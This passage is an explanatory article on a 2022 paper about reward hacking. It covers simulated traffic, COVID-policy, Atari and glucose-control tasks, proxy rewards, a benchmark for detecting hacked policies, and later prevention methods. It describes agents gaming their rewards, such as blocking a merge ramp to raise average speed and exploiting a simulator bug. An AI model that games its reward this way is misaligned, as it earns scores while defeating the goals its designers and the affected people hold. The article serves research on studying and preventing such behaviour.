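# "The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022)

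## What did the paper test, and how?

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* is a 2022 machine learning paper about reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt wrote nine deliberately faulty scoring rules for four simulated tasks, trained agents of varying capability on them, and measured how well the agents served the goal behind each rule. More capable agents often served that goal worse, sometimes with an abrupt drop as capability increased. They also proposed a benchmark for detecting agents that have gone wrong in this way.

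Pan was then at the California Institute of Technology, and Bhatia and Steinhardt were at the University of California, Berkeley. They first presented the work as a poster at a 2021 workshop on deep reinforcement learning, part of the NeurIPS machine learning conference. They posted *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* to the preprint server arXiv on 10 January 2022 and revised it on 14 February. The final version appeared at ICLR, another machine learning conference, held online from 25 to 29 April 2022.

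Reports of reward hacking were already common, and Pan and colleagues cite several. Two came from grid worlds, toy environments in which an agent moves between squares on a small board. One had a boat race on a 3-by-3 grid, and the other had a robot watering tomatoes on a 5-by-7 grid. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiding agents learned to run away from the seekers forever, because nothing penalised them for leaving the play area. An agent playing the video game Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth without ever winning the point. In other cases, an agent kept optimising a learned reward until its predicted score was high but its actual score was low. Pan and colleagues found that systematic work on when and how reward hacking arises was lacking. Nobody had taken several complex tasks, held a flawed reward fixed, and increased the agent's capability step by step.

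### Rewards, policies and proxies

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, takes an action, and gets back a number called a reward. It does this many thousands of times, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent's policy is the rule it ends up with for choosing actions based on what it observes. In this paper, every policy is a neural network.

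The owner of a cleaning robot wants a clean floor, but the robot can't measure cleanliness directly, so its designer rewards it for every moment its cameras show no mess. The state of the floor is the true reward, which the designer cares about, and the camera reading is the proxy reward, which the robot learns to maximise. While the robot is unskilled, sweeping is the only way it has found to make messes disappear from view, so both rewards rise together. But if it discovers how to close its cameras, it can earn the full proxy reward while the floor stays dirty, which is called reward hacking. Dario Amodei and colleagues made the example famous in 2016, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) still uses it to introduce the subject.

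Designers use proxies because the real goal is often hard to measure. Pan and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that should improve its users' well-being. Server logs don't record well-being, so engineers use clicks or watch time instead, and YouTube's emphasis on watch time harmed user satisfaction.

A little notation makes the idea exact. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write the return of a policy π under a reward function R as

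J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here s and a are the state and action at each time step, E is the average over many runs, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The factor (1 − γ) only rescales the total. Training looks for a policy with a high J under the proxy, while the designer wants a high J under the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward.

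Pan and colleagues call any proxy reward misspecified if it differs from the true reward in one of the ways described below, whether or not training on it does any damage. They could therefore find that a misspecified reward is harmless. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use the term more narrowly. They call a proxy misspecified only if the best policy under the proxy earns less true reward than the best policy under the true reward.

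### The four environments

Pan and colleagues looked for tasks with complicated dynamics and several conflicting goals. They chose four, all from existing simulators, and supplied their own rewards.

The traffic task runs on Flow, which extends a traffic simulator called SUMO. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely accepted approximation of human driving in which each car goes as fast as it can and slows down when it gets too close to the car in front. A learned policy drives the rest. It sets each car's acceleration using only the position and speed of that car and of the cars immediately ahead and behind. The task has two road layouts. In the merge network, cars on an on-ramp try to join a highway. In the bottleneck network, the road narrows from four lanes to two and then to one, and one to four cars driven by the policy share it with 10 to 20 simulated human drivers.

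In the COVID task, the policy sets a government's pandemic rules. The simulator moves each member of a population through the stages of a standard epidemic model (susceptible, exposed, infected, recovered), using population and infection data based on Austin, Texas. Every day the policy receives test results, which only partly indicate the true number of infections. It then tightens the rules, loosens them or leaves them unchanged. The rules have five stages, with stricter stages being better for public health but worse for the economy.

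The third consideration in the COVID task is political cost. Pan and colleagues reason that restrictions imposed without clear signs of infection may cause public unrest.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policies for both traffic and COVID. It improves a policy through repeated updates and limits how much each one can change it.

Riverraid is an Atari game from the OpenAI Gym collection. The player flies a plane over a river and scores points by destroying enemies and passing checkpoints. The policy receives the screen's raw pixels and picks one of eighteen actions, each a movement or a shot. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained the policy with IMPALA, an algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of the game in parallel.

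The last task, blood glucose control, builds on an FDA-approved simulator of patients with Type 1 diabetes. The simulated patient eats meals and wears a glucose monitor with noisy readings. Every five minutes, the policy receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and sets the next insulin dose. The policy is trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm suited to continuous actions such as doses.

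### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues sort their proxies into three kinds, and they illustrate each with traffic.

*Misweighting* means that the proxy includes the right considerations but weights them wrongly. Suppose a city wants to reduce both commute time T and acceleration A, since hard acceleration burns fuel and so emits carbon. The true reward might be −(T + wA), where w is the weight on acceleration. A proxy with a smaller w penalises these emissions too lightly.

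An *ontological* misspecification uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. Congestion, for example, could be measured by average commute time or by average speed. The two are nearly interchangeable for ordinary traffic, but whoever designs the reward function has to choose one.

*Scope* errors arise when the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that cannot afford to monitor speeds on every road may monitor only its highways, and a system that optimises those speeds can push congestion onto local streets.

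The nine proxies are as follows.

| Environment | Kind | True objective | Flaw in the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too lightly |
| Traffic | Misweighting | As above | Penalises lane changes too lightly |
| Traffic | Ontological | As above | Uses average speed in place of commute time |
| Traffic | Scope | As above | Measures speed only near the merge |
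| COVID | Misweighting | Balance of economic, health and political costs | Gives too little weight to health |
| COVID | Ontological | As above | Leaves out political cost |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Points scored while moving smoothly | Gives too little weight to smooth movement |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Game score | Rewards survival and penalises shooting |
| Glucose | Ontological | Low treatment cost | Uses health risk in place of cost |

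Some of the classifications are debatable. Leaving out political cost counts as an ontological error, but it could equally be described as a misweighting with a weight of zero. The traffic proxy with a scope error measures speed near the merge, so it also appears to replace commute time with speed, which is the ontological error in the row above. The lane-change row makes sense only if the true reward also penalises lane changes, but the paper's summary of the traffic objective mentions only commutes and accelerations. These problems don't affect the measurements, but they leave little basis for comparing the kinds of error, especially since there is only one example of a scope error and six of the nine proxies belong to traffic or COVID.

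The second Riverraid proxy rewards the plane for staying alive as long as possible while firing as little as possible, which the authors call a "pacifist run". This is an odd goal for a game whose points come largely from shooting things.

### Training and evaluation

For every pair of rewards, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt train an agent on the proxy alone and then score the finished policy on the true reward. They repeat this with agents of different capability and compare the two scores. If both scores rise with capability, the proxy is still a good guide to the true reward, but if the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, the more capable agents are exploiting the proxy's flaw.

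Pan and colleagues use "capability" to mean optimisation power, or how large a space of policies an agent can effectively search. They cannot measure this directly, so they vary four things that should affect it.

The main variable is model size, which Pan et al. vary for all nine proxies. Each agent has an actor network, which chooses the actions, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward will follow. They always make the two networks the same size, and change their width and depth so that the number of parameters grows by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment. Where a simulator's original code includes training settings, they keep those settings except for the learning rate and network size.

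The other three serve as checks on the first, since a larger network does not always make a more capable agent. The authors test each of them in one environment:

- In Riverraid they vary the number of training steps, using the proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement.
- In traffic they vary the precision of the agent's actions. They round each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number ε, so that with ε at 0.5 an intended acceleration of 1.3 becomes 1.5. A smaller ε gives the agent finer control.
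- In the COVID task they vary the share of the population that gets a random test. More testing gives the policy a better picture of the epidemic.

Training time was added late; the workshop abstract lists only the other three measures. The paper has nine tests of model size and only one of each other measure, so a claim about "capability" in general depends mostly on the results for model size.

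Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt chose both rewards in each pair, including the one they call "true". No one asked commuters, patients or the residents of Austin what they wanted. Choosing the true reward themselves lets the researchers calculate it exactly for any policy, a large practical advantage that the designer of a real system usually lacks. The scores show how far training on one formula drives an agent away from another, so a reader who would have picked a different second formula may see a different result.

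In the glucose control task, Pan and colleagues train the policy on a medical index of the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. They use treatment cost as the true reward because a poorer patient might choose the cheapest plan, although their summary table gives the objective as minimising health risk. Laidlaw and colleagues reuse the simulator but reverse the roles, with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritises keeping insulin costs low. An agent that keeps its patient healthy at great expense is therefore a reward hacker in the original experiment but close to ideal in the later one.

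The same argument applies to the COVID task, though less strongly. Someone who thinks a government should act early regardless of public opinion would leave political cost out of the true reward, and the proxy that omits it would then have no flaw.

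## Do more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more, and does the change come suddenly?

Larger networks earned less true reward under five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases the true reward dropped abruptly at a particular network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Three of these drops occurred in the traffic task, under the proxies that penalise lane changes too lightly, replace commute time with average speed, or measure speed only near the merge. The fourth occurred under the COVID proxy that leaves out political cost. In the glucose task the true reward fell too, but not abruptly.

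Four of the nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew: the traffic proxy that penalises acceleration too lightly, the COVID proxy that gives too little weight to health, and both Riverraid proxies. The other five did harm, which fits the published abstract's claim that more capable agents "often" exploit a flawed reward. The 2021 workshop abstract had "typically". Misweighting did harm in one case out of four, and ontological errors in three out of four. This difference is roughly what one would expect, since a reward that gives a concern too little weight still gives the agent some incentive to attend to it, but four cases of each kind can't establish a pattern.

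The plots in the body of the paper show three selected environments where the true reward falls. The accompanying text says that the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls as models grow, and doesn't mention any exceptions. The summary table is a better guide to the overall results because it also includes four harmless proxies.

### Training time, finer control and better information

Pan and colleagues' three other measures of capability, each tried with one proxy, gave these results.

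| What they increased | Proxy | Proxy reward | True reward | Had this proxy done harm as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Riverraid, too little weight on smooth movement | Rose | Rose at first, then fell | No |
| Precision of actions | Traffic, average speed in place of commute time | Roughly constant | Fell | Yes |
| Share of population tested | COVID, political cost left out | No clear change | Fell slightly | Yes |

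The true reward ends up lower in every row. But the abstract describes more capable agents as earning more proxy reward and less true reward, and in traffic and COVID they earn less true reward without earning more proxy reward. If finer control doesn't help an agent earn more of the proxy reward it trains on, it is doubtful that the agent became more capable in the relevant sense. Many policies may earn about the same proxy reward while differing widely in true reward, and nothing in training favours those with higher true reward.

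The Riverraid result is more informative because training the network for longer did harm under this proxy, although making it larger did not. A proxy that is harmless in the size sweep may therefore still cause harm in a longer training run. The traffic and COVID checks both used proxies that had already caused harm in the size sweep, so they don't show whether the other harmless proxies would have stayed harmless.

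### What the agents did

In the merge network, with average speed as the proxy, the smaller policies drove their cars from the ramp onto the highway and slowed the other traffic slightly. The larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

An invented example shows how stopping a car on the ramp can raise the average speed. Ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, all moving at 20 metres per second. The ramp car then stops, and the other ten, with nobody merging in front of them, speed up to 25. The average rises to 250/11, or about 22.7, although the stopped car never finishes its trip. Any highway speed above 22 metres per second would raise the average even with the ramp car stopped, and the speedup needed is smaller when there are more highway cars.

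Commute time leads to the opposite conclusion. If each trip is two kilometres long, the ten highway cars now take 80 seconds instead of 100, saving 200 seconds in total. Once the ramp car has been stuck for 200 seconds longer than its trip would have taken, the average commute is worse than before, and it keeps getting worse while the car stays there.

Even a very small network can output steady braking, so the smaller networks could probably have represented the policy of stopping, but training did not lead them to it. This may be because a car that merges at a crawl holds up everyone behind it. If an agent gradually slowed its ramp car, the average speed might fall before it rose.

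In the COVID task, the larger policy tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept intensive care use low and also kept the average level of restrictions low, which is better for the economy, so the policy did well on everything in its proxy reward. But it imposed rules while the public could see few signs of infection, and the true reward, unlike the proxy, includes a political penalty for this.

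In Riverraid, the "pacifist" proxy reward and the true reward rose together as agents got larger, even though the proxy penalises shooting. The larger agents steered better and survived much longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which earn points. Some agents, however, found a simulator bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock keeps running, and they collected a high pacifist reward without flying anywhere. This is reward hacking by any ordinary definition, but it doesn't appear in the summary table, which shows only whether the true reward falls as networks grow.

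The glucose result depends on prices. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and at those prices the larger network's treatment cost more overall. One avoided visit pays for about 4,219 extra units, so a hypothetical patient given ten extra units a day would have to avoid a visit about every 14 months for the treatment to break even. If insulin cost $0.10 a unit, one avoided visit would pay for 13,500 extra units, and the same policy might cost less overall than the smaller network's.

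### Do the two rewards have to conflict from the start?

Pan and colleagues tested whether reward hacking happens only when the proxy is weakly related to the true reward. They used the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1, when one quantity falls in step as the other rises, to 1, when they rise together. For a given network size, they took one snapshot of the policy from the first 1% of training and another from the point where it earned its highest proxy reward, then calculated the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 30 rollouts.

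The correlation between the proxy and true rewards was mostly strong and positive, though somewhat lower for the trained policy than for the early one, and hacking still occurred. Of the four environments the paper reports for this test, only the merge network with average speed in place of commute time had a negative correlation. This is awkward for the paper because the merge is its opening example, and checking the correlation there would have given a designer some warning. In the other cases of hacking, the positive correlation would have falsely reassured the designer.

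An agent can hack a proxy reward that correlates with the true one. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between runs of the same policy, which doesn't show how the two rewards change as training moves an agent from one policy to another. Suppose three runs of a small network earn proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 5, 6 and 7. Three runs of a large network earn proxy rewards of 4, 5 and 6 and true rewards of 2, 3 and 4. Within each network the correlation is a perfect 1, perhaps because light traffic in a run raises both scores. But the average proxy reward is higher for the large network (5 rather than 2), while the average true reward is lower (3 rather than 6). Later work on prevention measures the correlation under a fixed reference policy.

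Thirty runs also give a fairly rough estimate of the correlation. By the standard approximation, a measured value of 0.8 is compatible with a true value between about 0.62 and 0.90. The estimate is precise enough to distinguish a strong positive correlation from a negative one, but a modest difference between an early and a trained snapshot could be noise.

### Is the sudden drop real?

Pan and colleagues define a phase transition in words, as a threshold where the proxy reward rises rapidly, the true reward drops rapidly, and the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively. They mark these thresholds on their plots. Language model researchers have a score for suddenness that divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. A similar score would make the paper's four transitions easier to check.

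They also say they will describe the behaviour behind three of the transitions but describe only two, the merge and the COVID response. The merge is a clear change in kind, since a car either joins the highway or stays on the ramp. The COVID case is less clear, because a policy could shift the timing of its restrictions gradually, by a few days at a time.

Research on language models raises a broader objection. In 2022 several groups reported "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the models. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all five digits are right. As p rises in even steps from 0.5 to 0.9, the score p⁵ goes from 0.03 to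 0.08, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.59, while the expected number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 0.5. The model improves steadily, but the all-or-nothing score makes the improvement look sudden. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, the paper found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the model's top choice is correct.

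Commute time can make a gradual change in driving look sudden, even though the rewards in the traffic task are not all-or-nothing, because the time for a trip is its distance divided by the speed. A car covering two kilometres needs 100 seconds at 20 metres per second, 400 seconds at 5 and 2,000 seconds at 1. The average commute could therefore have risen sharply among the largest networks even if each network drove the ramp car only a little more slowly than the next smaller one.

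The objection doesn't refute the merge result, however. The proxy reward, average speed, is a linear average of the cars' speeds, with no such distortion, and Pan and colleagues report that it rises rapidly at the same threshold. The cars also behaved differently above and below that threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves write that their paper does not claim emergent abilities are impossible. A survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. For the merge, the most useful extra figure would be the share of ramp cars that join the highway at each network size. If that share fell gradually, the change would look much less sudden.

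Schaeffer and colleagues point out that sparse sampling can also make a gradual change look sudden. A sweep that spans up to a 10,000-fold range leaves wide gaps unless it includes many sizes, and a steep decline within a gap looks the same as a sudden drop.

### One training run or many?

Chance may matter more than the choice of metric. A neural network starts training from random values, and in reinforcement learning its early actions are also partly random, so two runs with identical settings but different random seeds can produce different policies. Averaging over many rollouts doesn't capture this variation, because the rollouts all come from one trained policy. The text of *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* doesn't give the number of training runs for each network size. Wu (2024), in lecture slides from MIT, says that deep reinforcement learning studies typically use five or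 fewer runs because training is expensive. *Steering RL Training*, a later comparison of ways to curb reward hacking in models that write code, describes multiple seeds as critical to understanding how well each method works.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, show how misleading a single run per model size can be. They trained small language models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer sums and one that had failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but the most common result, which a researcher with one run is likely to see, jumped from failure to success. The split remained when they replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, so this problem differs from the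 one Schaeffer and colleagues raised.

They found the same split in a larger model. They took the open language model family Qwen2.5, reset its last layers to random values 80 times, and trained each copy on the same mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. Copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version fell into two clusters, while copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently performed at or above chance. A follow-up, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), examined five model sizes with ten random starts each and found that sharp jumps also occur at random during training.

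In the merge example, a gradual change could look sudden if a researcher trained only one network of each size. If networks of five increasing sizes had a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning to block the ramp, the researcher would have a 57% chance of seeing a single switch, with all the smaller networks merging and all the larger ones blocking. A second researcher could repeat the experiment and find the switch at a different size.

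The comparison is only suggestive, because Zhao and colleagues studied language models, while Pan and colleagues trained much smaller networks by trial and error. But it fits the merge experiment, where the damaging policy is simple enough for a small network but seems hard to find.

Pan and colleagues argue that phase transitions come with little warning, so extrapolating from smaller models will miss some cases of reward hacking. If the chance of hacking rises gradually, a developer could get a warning by training many small models and looking for the few that already misbehave. This would not always work. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, no runs succeeded below a minimum size, three layers deep or two attention heads wide. Success then appeared abruptly in some runs, well before it became the usual outcome.

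### How far do the four transitions generalise?

Three of the four transitions come from one traffic simulator with the same model of human driving, so they are closer to variations on one experiment than to independent findings. All four, including the COVID case, come from agents trained with PPO. Pan and colleagues used other training algorithms for Riverraid and the glucose task, and none of the three proxies there produced a transition. Since the algorithm changed along with the environment, the results can't separate their effects. Traffic may offer an unusual number of ways to gain by blocking someone else, or PPO may be prone to sudden switches between policies. Training the traffic agents with a second algorithm, over many seeds, would help to tell these explanations apart.

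## Can reward hacking be detected or prevented when the true reward is hidden?

Reward hacking can be detected and prevented to some degree, but only with outside information about which behaviour is acceptable. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* introduces a benchmark, Polynomaly, in which a detector must pick out bad policies without seeing their true reward. The detector is given a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable though not the best possible. Later researchers used a similar reference policy to prevent hacking during training.

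### How the detectors work

Pan and colleagues trained policies of many sizes in the traffic and COVID environments and estimated each one's true reward by averaging over 5 rollouts in traffic and 32 in COVID. One author labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with the others'. They excluded the ambiguous policies from the benchmark. The trusted policy is a small or medium-sized network, because the earlier experiments suggested that such networks earn a reasonable true reward without hacking.

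A detector then runs the unknown policy in the simulator. At every tenth step in traffic, and every step in COVID, it takes the state that the unknown policy has reached and computes two action distributions. P holds the probabilities that the unknown policy gives to its possible actions in that state, and Q holds those that the trusted policy would give. If P and Q are far apart, the trusted policy would probably have acted differently, which may be a sign of hacking. The detectors measure the gap with one of two formulas:

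JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Hellinger(P, Q) = ½ ∫ (√dP − √dQ)²

The first formula is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, in which KL(P‖M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P/M) over actions drawn from P. The second is the square of the usual Hellinger distance. Squaring doesn't change which of two distances is larger, but it can change which of two policies scores higher once the detector averages over many steps.

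Suppose the trusted COVID policy keeps the current rules with probability 0.8 and tightens or loosens them with probability 0.1 each, while the unknown policy tightens them with probability 0.8 and keeps or loosens them with probability 0.1 each. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two policies is about 0.31 out of a maximum of 0.69, using natural logarithms, and the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.33 out of a maximum of 1.

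A detector scores each policy by either the mean of these gaps or their range, the largest minus the smallest. The two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. A policy that matches the trusted one on 199 days out of 200 and differs completely on the remaining day has a mean squared Hellinger distance of only 0.005 but a range of 1. A policy that differs by 0.3 every day has a mean of 0.3 and a range of zero.

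### How well do they work?

Pan and colleagues report the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Set | Policies | Problematic | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
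| Merge, ontological | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, ontological | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one set. In the merge network with average speed as the proxy, where the larger policies stop their cars on the ramp, both mean-based detectors do little better than guessing. Pan and colleagues take the uneven results as a sign that future detectors could beat all of these baselines. But someone facing a new environment wouldn't know which detector suits it.

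The sets are also very small, with 74 policies in all, 38 of them problematic. COVID has six problematic and seven acceptable policies, which make 42 pairs. The detector scored 88.1% by ranking 37 of those pairs correctly, and random scores would do at least that well about 1.1% of the time. For the bottleneck, it scored 88.9% by ranking 24 of 27 pairs correctly, and random scores would do at least that well about 3.2% of the time. Each of the three acceptable bottleneck policies appears in nine pairs and so accounts for a third of the score.

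Pan and colleagues' other measure is less informative. The F-1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) and recall (the share of problematic policies that the detector flags). They report the highest F-1 that each detector reaches at any threshold. In the merge misweighting set, flagging all ten policies gives a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, so

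F-1 = 2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.824

All three detectors score exactly 0.824 on this set, the same as flagging everything. The range detector also only matches that baseline on the merge scope set (0.720) and the bottleneck set (0.857), so five of the fifteen published F-1 scores are no better than flagging everything. A user without labels also could not find the best threshold.

### Does "problematic" mean reward hacking?

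Seven of the ten policies in Polynomaly's merge misweighting set are labelled "problematic", yet the set probably uses the proxy that underpenalises acceleration, which the paper's summary table lists as harmless. The paper doesn't state this match outright, but Pan and colleagues built two misweighted traffic proxies, one for acceleration and one for lane changes, and Polynomaly has two misweighted traffic sets, one for each road layout. Lane changes fit the bottleneck, where four lanes narrow to one, which leaves acceleration for the merge. The appendix figures also have separate labels for acceleration and the bottleneck, and the text beside them describes the proxy and true reward in the acceleration case as highly correlated and free of reward hacking.

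If the proxies are the same, the label and the table can still both be right, because the labels depend on how policies compare. A policy may rank low because its network is too small to drive well or because its training went badly, so a detector that flags it has not necessarily found reward hacking. Labels that required a high proxy reward as well as a low true reward would separate policies that exploit the proxy from those that simply drive badly.

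The detectors have a similar problem. They measure difference from the trusted policy, whose performance is only acceptable, so a policy that drives much better will look unusual too. A policy can also do harm through many small departures, none of which produces a large gap.

Treating hacks as anomalies has spread to work on language models that write code. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) follows Pan and colleagues in this and gives a detector a cluster of attempts, an adjustable share of which are benign. The detector can then compare attempts with the benign ones, much as Polynomaly compares a policy with a trusted one. This comparison becomes weaker as hacks make up more of the cluster.

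Pan and colleagues suggest that a detector could also help prevent reward hacking if it were included in the training objective, so that a policy loses reward for anomalous behaviour. They warn that the detector would have to be robust to this training, which would also push the policy towards behaviour that the detector misses.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

To prevent reward hacking, one needs a definition of it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (the conference version has "Gaming" in the title), offer a strict one. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

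J(π, R₁) < J(π′, R₁) and J(π, R₂) > J(π′, R₂)

Moving from π to π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and increasing the proxy reward cannot reduce the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward but less true reward than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

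That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and never cleans the kitchen, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first earns 0.6 under both rewards. The second earns 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward, so switching from the second to the first raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all random policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless one of those two exceptions holds, some small change in behaviour will raise one reward's sum and lower the other's.

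Almost any imperfect proxy is hackable by this standard, including the four that did no harm in Pan and colleagues' model-size experiments. A proxy counts as hackable if a damaging change exists, whether or not training would find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative and suggest that later work look for proxies that are safe with high probability or under limited optimisation.

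Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy that represents normal behaviour, such as ordinary human driving. They count a reward as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs, in the new definition, when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

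The correlation requirement excludes rewards that aren't plausible proxies, such as the exact negative of the true reward. An agent trained on that reward will do terribly because its designer chose a bad goal, rather than because the agent exploited a reasonable one. A mediocre policy also doesn't count as reward hacking if it still earns more true reward than the base policy. This test differs from looking for a decline as networks grow, because true reward can fall with network size and still remain above the base policy's level.

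### Staying close to normal behaviour

To prevent reward hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise a policy for visiting states and taking actions that are rare under the base policy. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is how often a policy is in state s and takes action a, with later visits discounted. A policy's return under a reward function R is the sum of μ(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under any reward function, so the method can work without knowing the true reward.

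They measure the change in occupancy with the χ² divergence, the average of μ_π/μ_base − 1 over the new policy's own states and actions. It grows quickly when the policy often does things that the base policy rarely does. Let G be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under that policy. If the new policy visits only states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits, their theorem guarantees that

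gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (G − √(1 − r²) · √χ²)

with the true gain measured in standard deviations too. For a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a divergence of 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 9, the bound drops to −0.375, and the true reward may have fallen.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r² under the base policy. A policy can gain from the remainder only by shifting its occupancy away from the base policy's, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits that gain to √(1 − r²) · √χ², where χ² is the divergence between the two occupancies. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) subtracts this amount from the proxy reward during training, which removes the incentive to exploit the remainder. The divergence can't be calculated exactly in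 a complex environment, so ORPO estimates it from the output of a second network that learns to distinguish the two policies' states and actions.

Developers who tune chatbots on human feedback commonly use a different penalty, based on how much the new policy's action distribution differs from the base policy's. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they diverge over many steps. In glucose control, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step has nearly the same action distribution, but the patient's glucose can drift far out of the healthy range. If each small underdose raised glucose by 1 mg/dL and nothing corrected it, 12 hours of five-minute steps would add 144 mg/dL. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

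They tested both penalties in three of Pan and colleagues' environments. The figures below are median true rewards over five training runs, with each method at its best penalty strength. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Base policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
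| Proxy with χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward itself | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevent the collapse caused by training on the proxy alone. The occupancy penalty also beats the base policy in all three environments, while the action penalty does so only in traffic, where the two are close. Training on the true reward gives a rough ceiling on performance. The occupancy penalty achieves about 84% of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and 86% in glucose. In COVID it achieves only 11%, so a penalty for leaving familiar behaviour can prevent collapse and still miss most of the possible improvement.

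The glucose result is weak evidence about the hacking that Pan and colleagues measured, because Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles of health and cost. They also chose the best penalty strengths using the true reward, which a designer would not have. But the occupancy penalty performed well over a wider range of strengths than the action penalty, so a designer may not need to choose its strength precisely.

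Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same three environments to test a way of repairing the proxy reward itself with preference labels. They simulated the labels because collecting enough from experts would have cost too much, so their test also relied on information that is scarce outside a simulator.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

A proxy and a correlation do not identify one true reward. Many different rewards could have a correlation of 0.8 with average speed under normal driving. Liu and colleagues train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them, an approach called max-min optimisation. They solve the search for the worst reward exactly, and the policy then maximises

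r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

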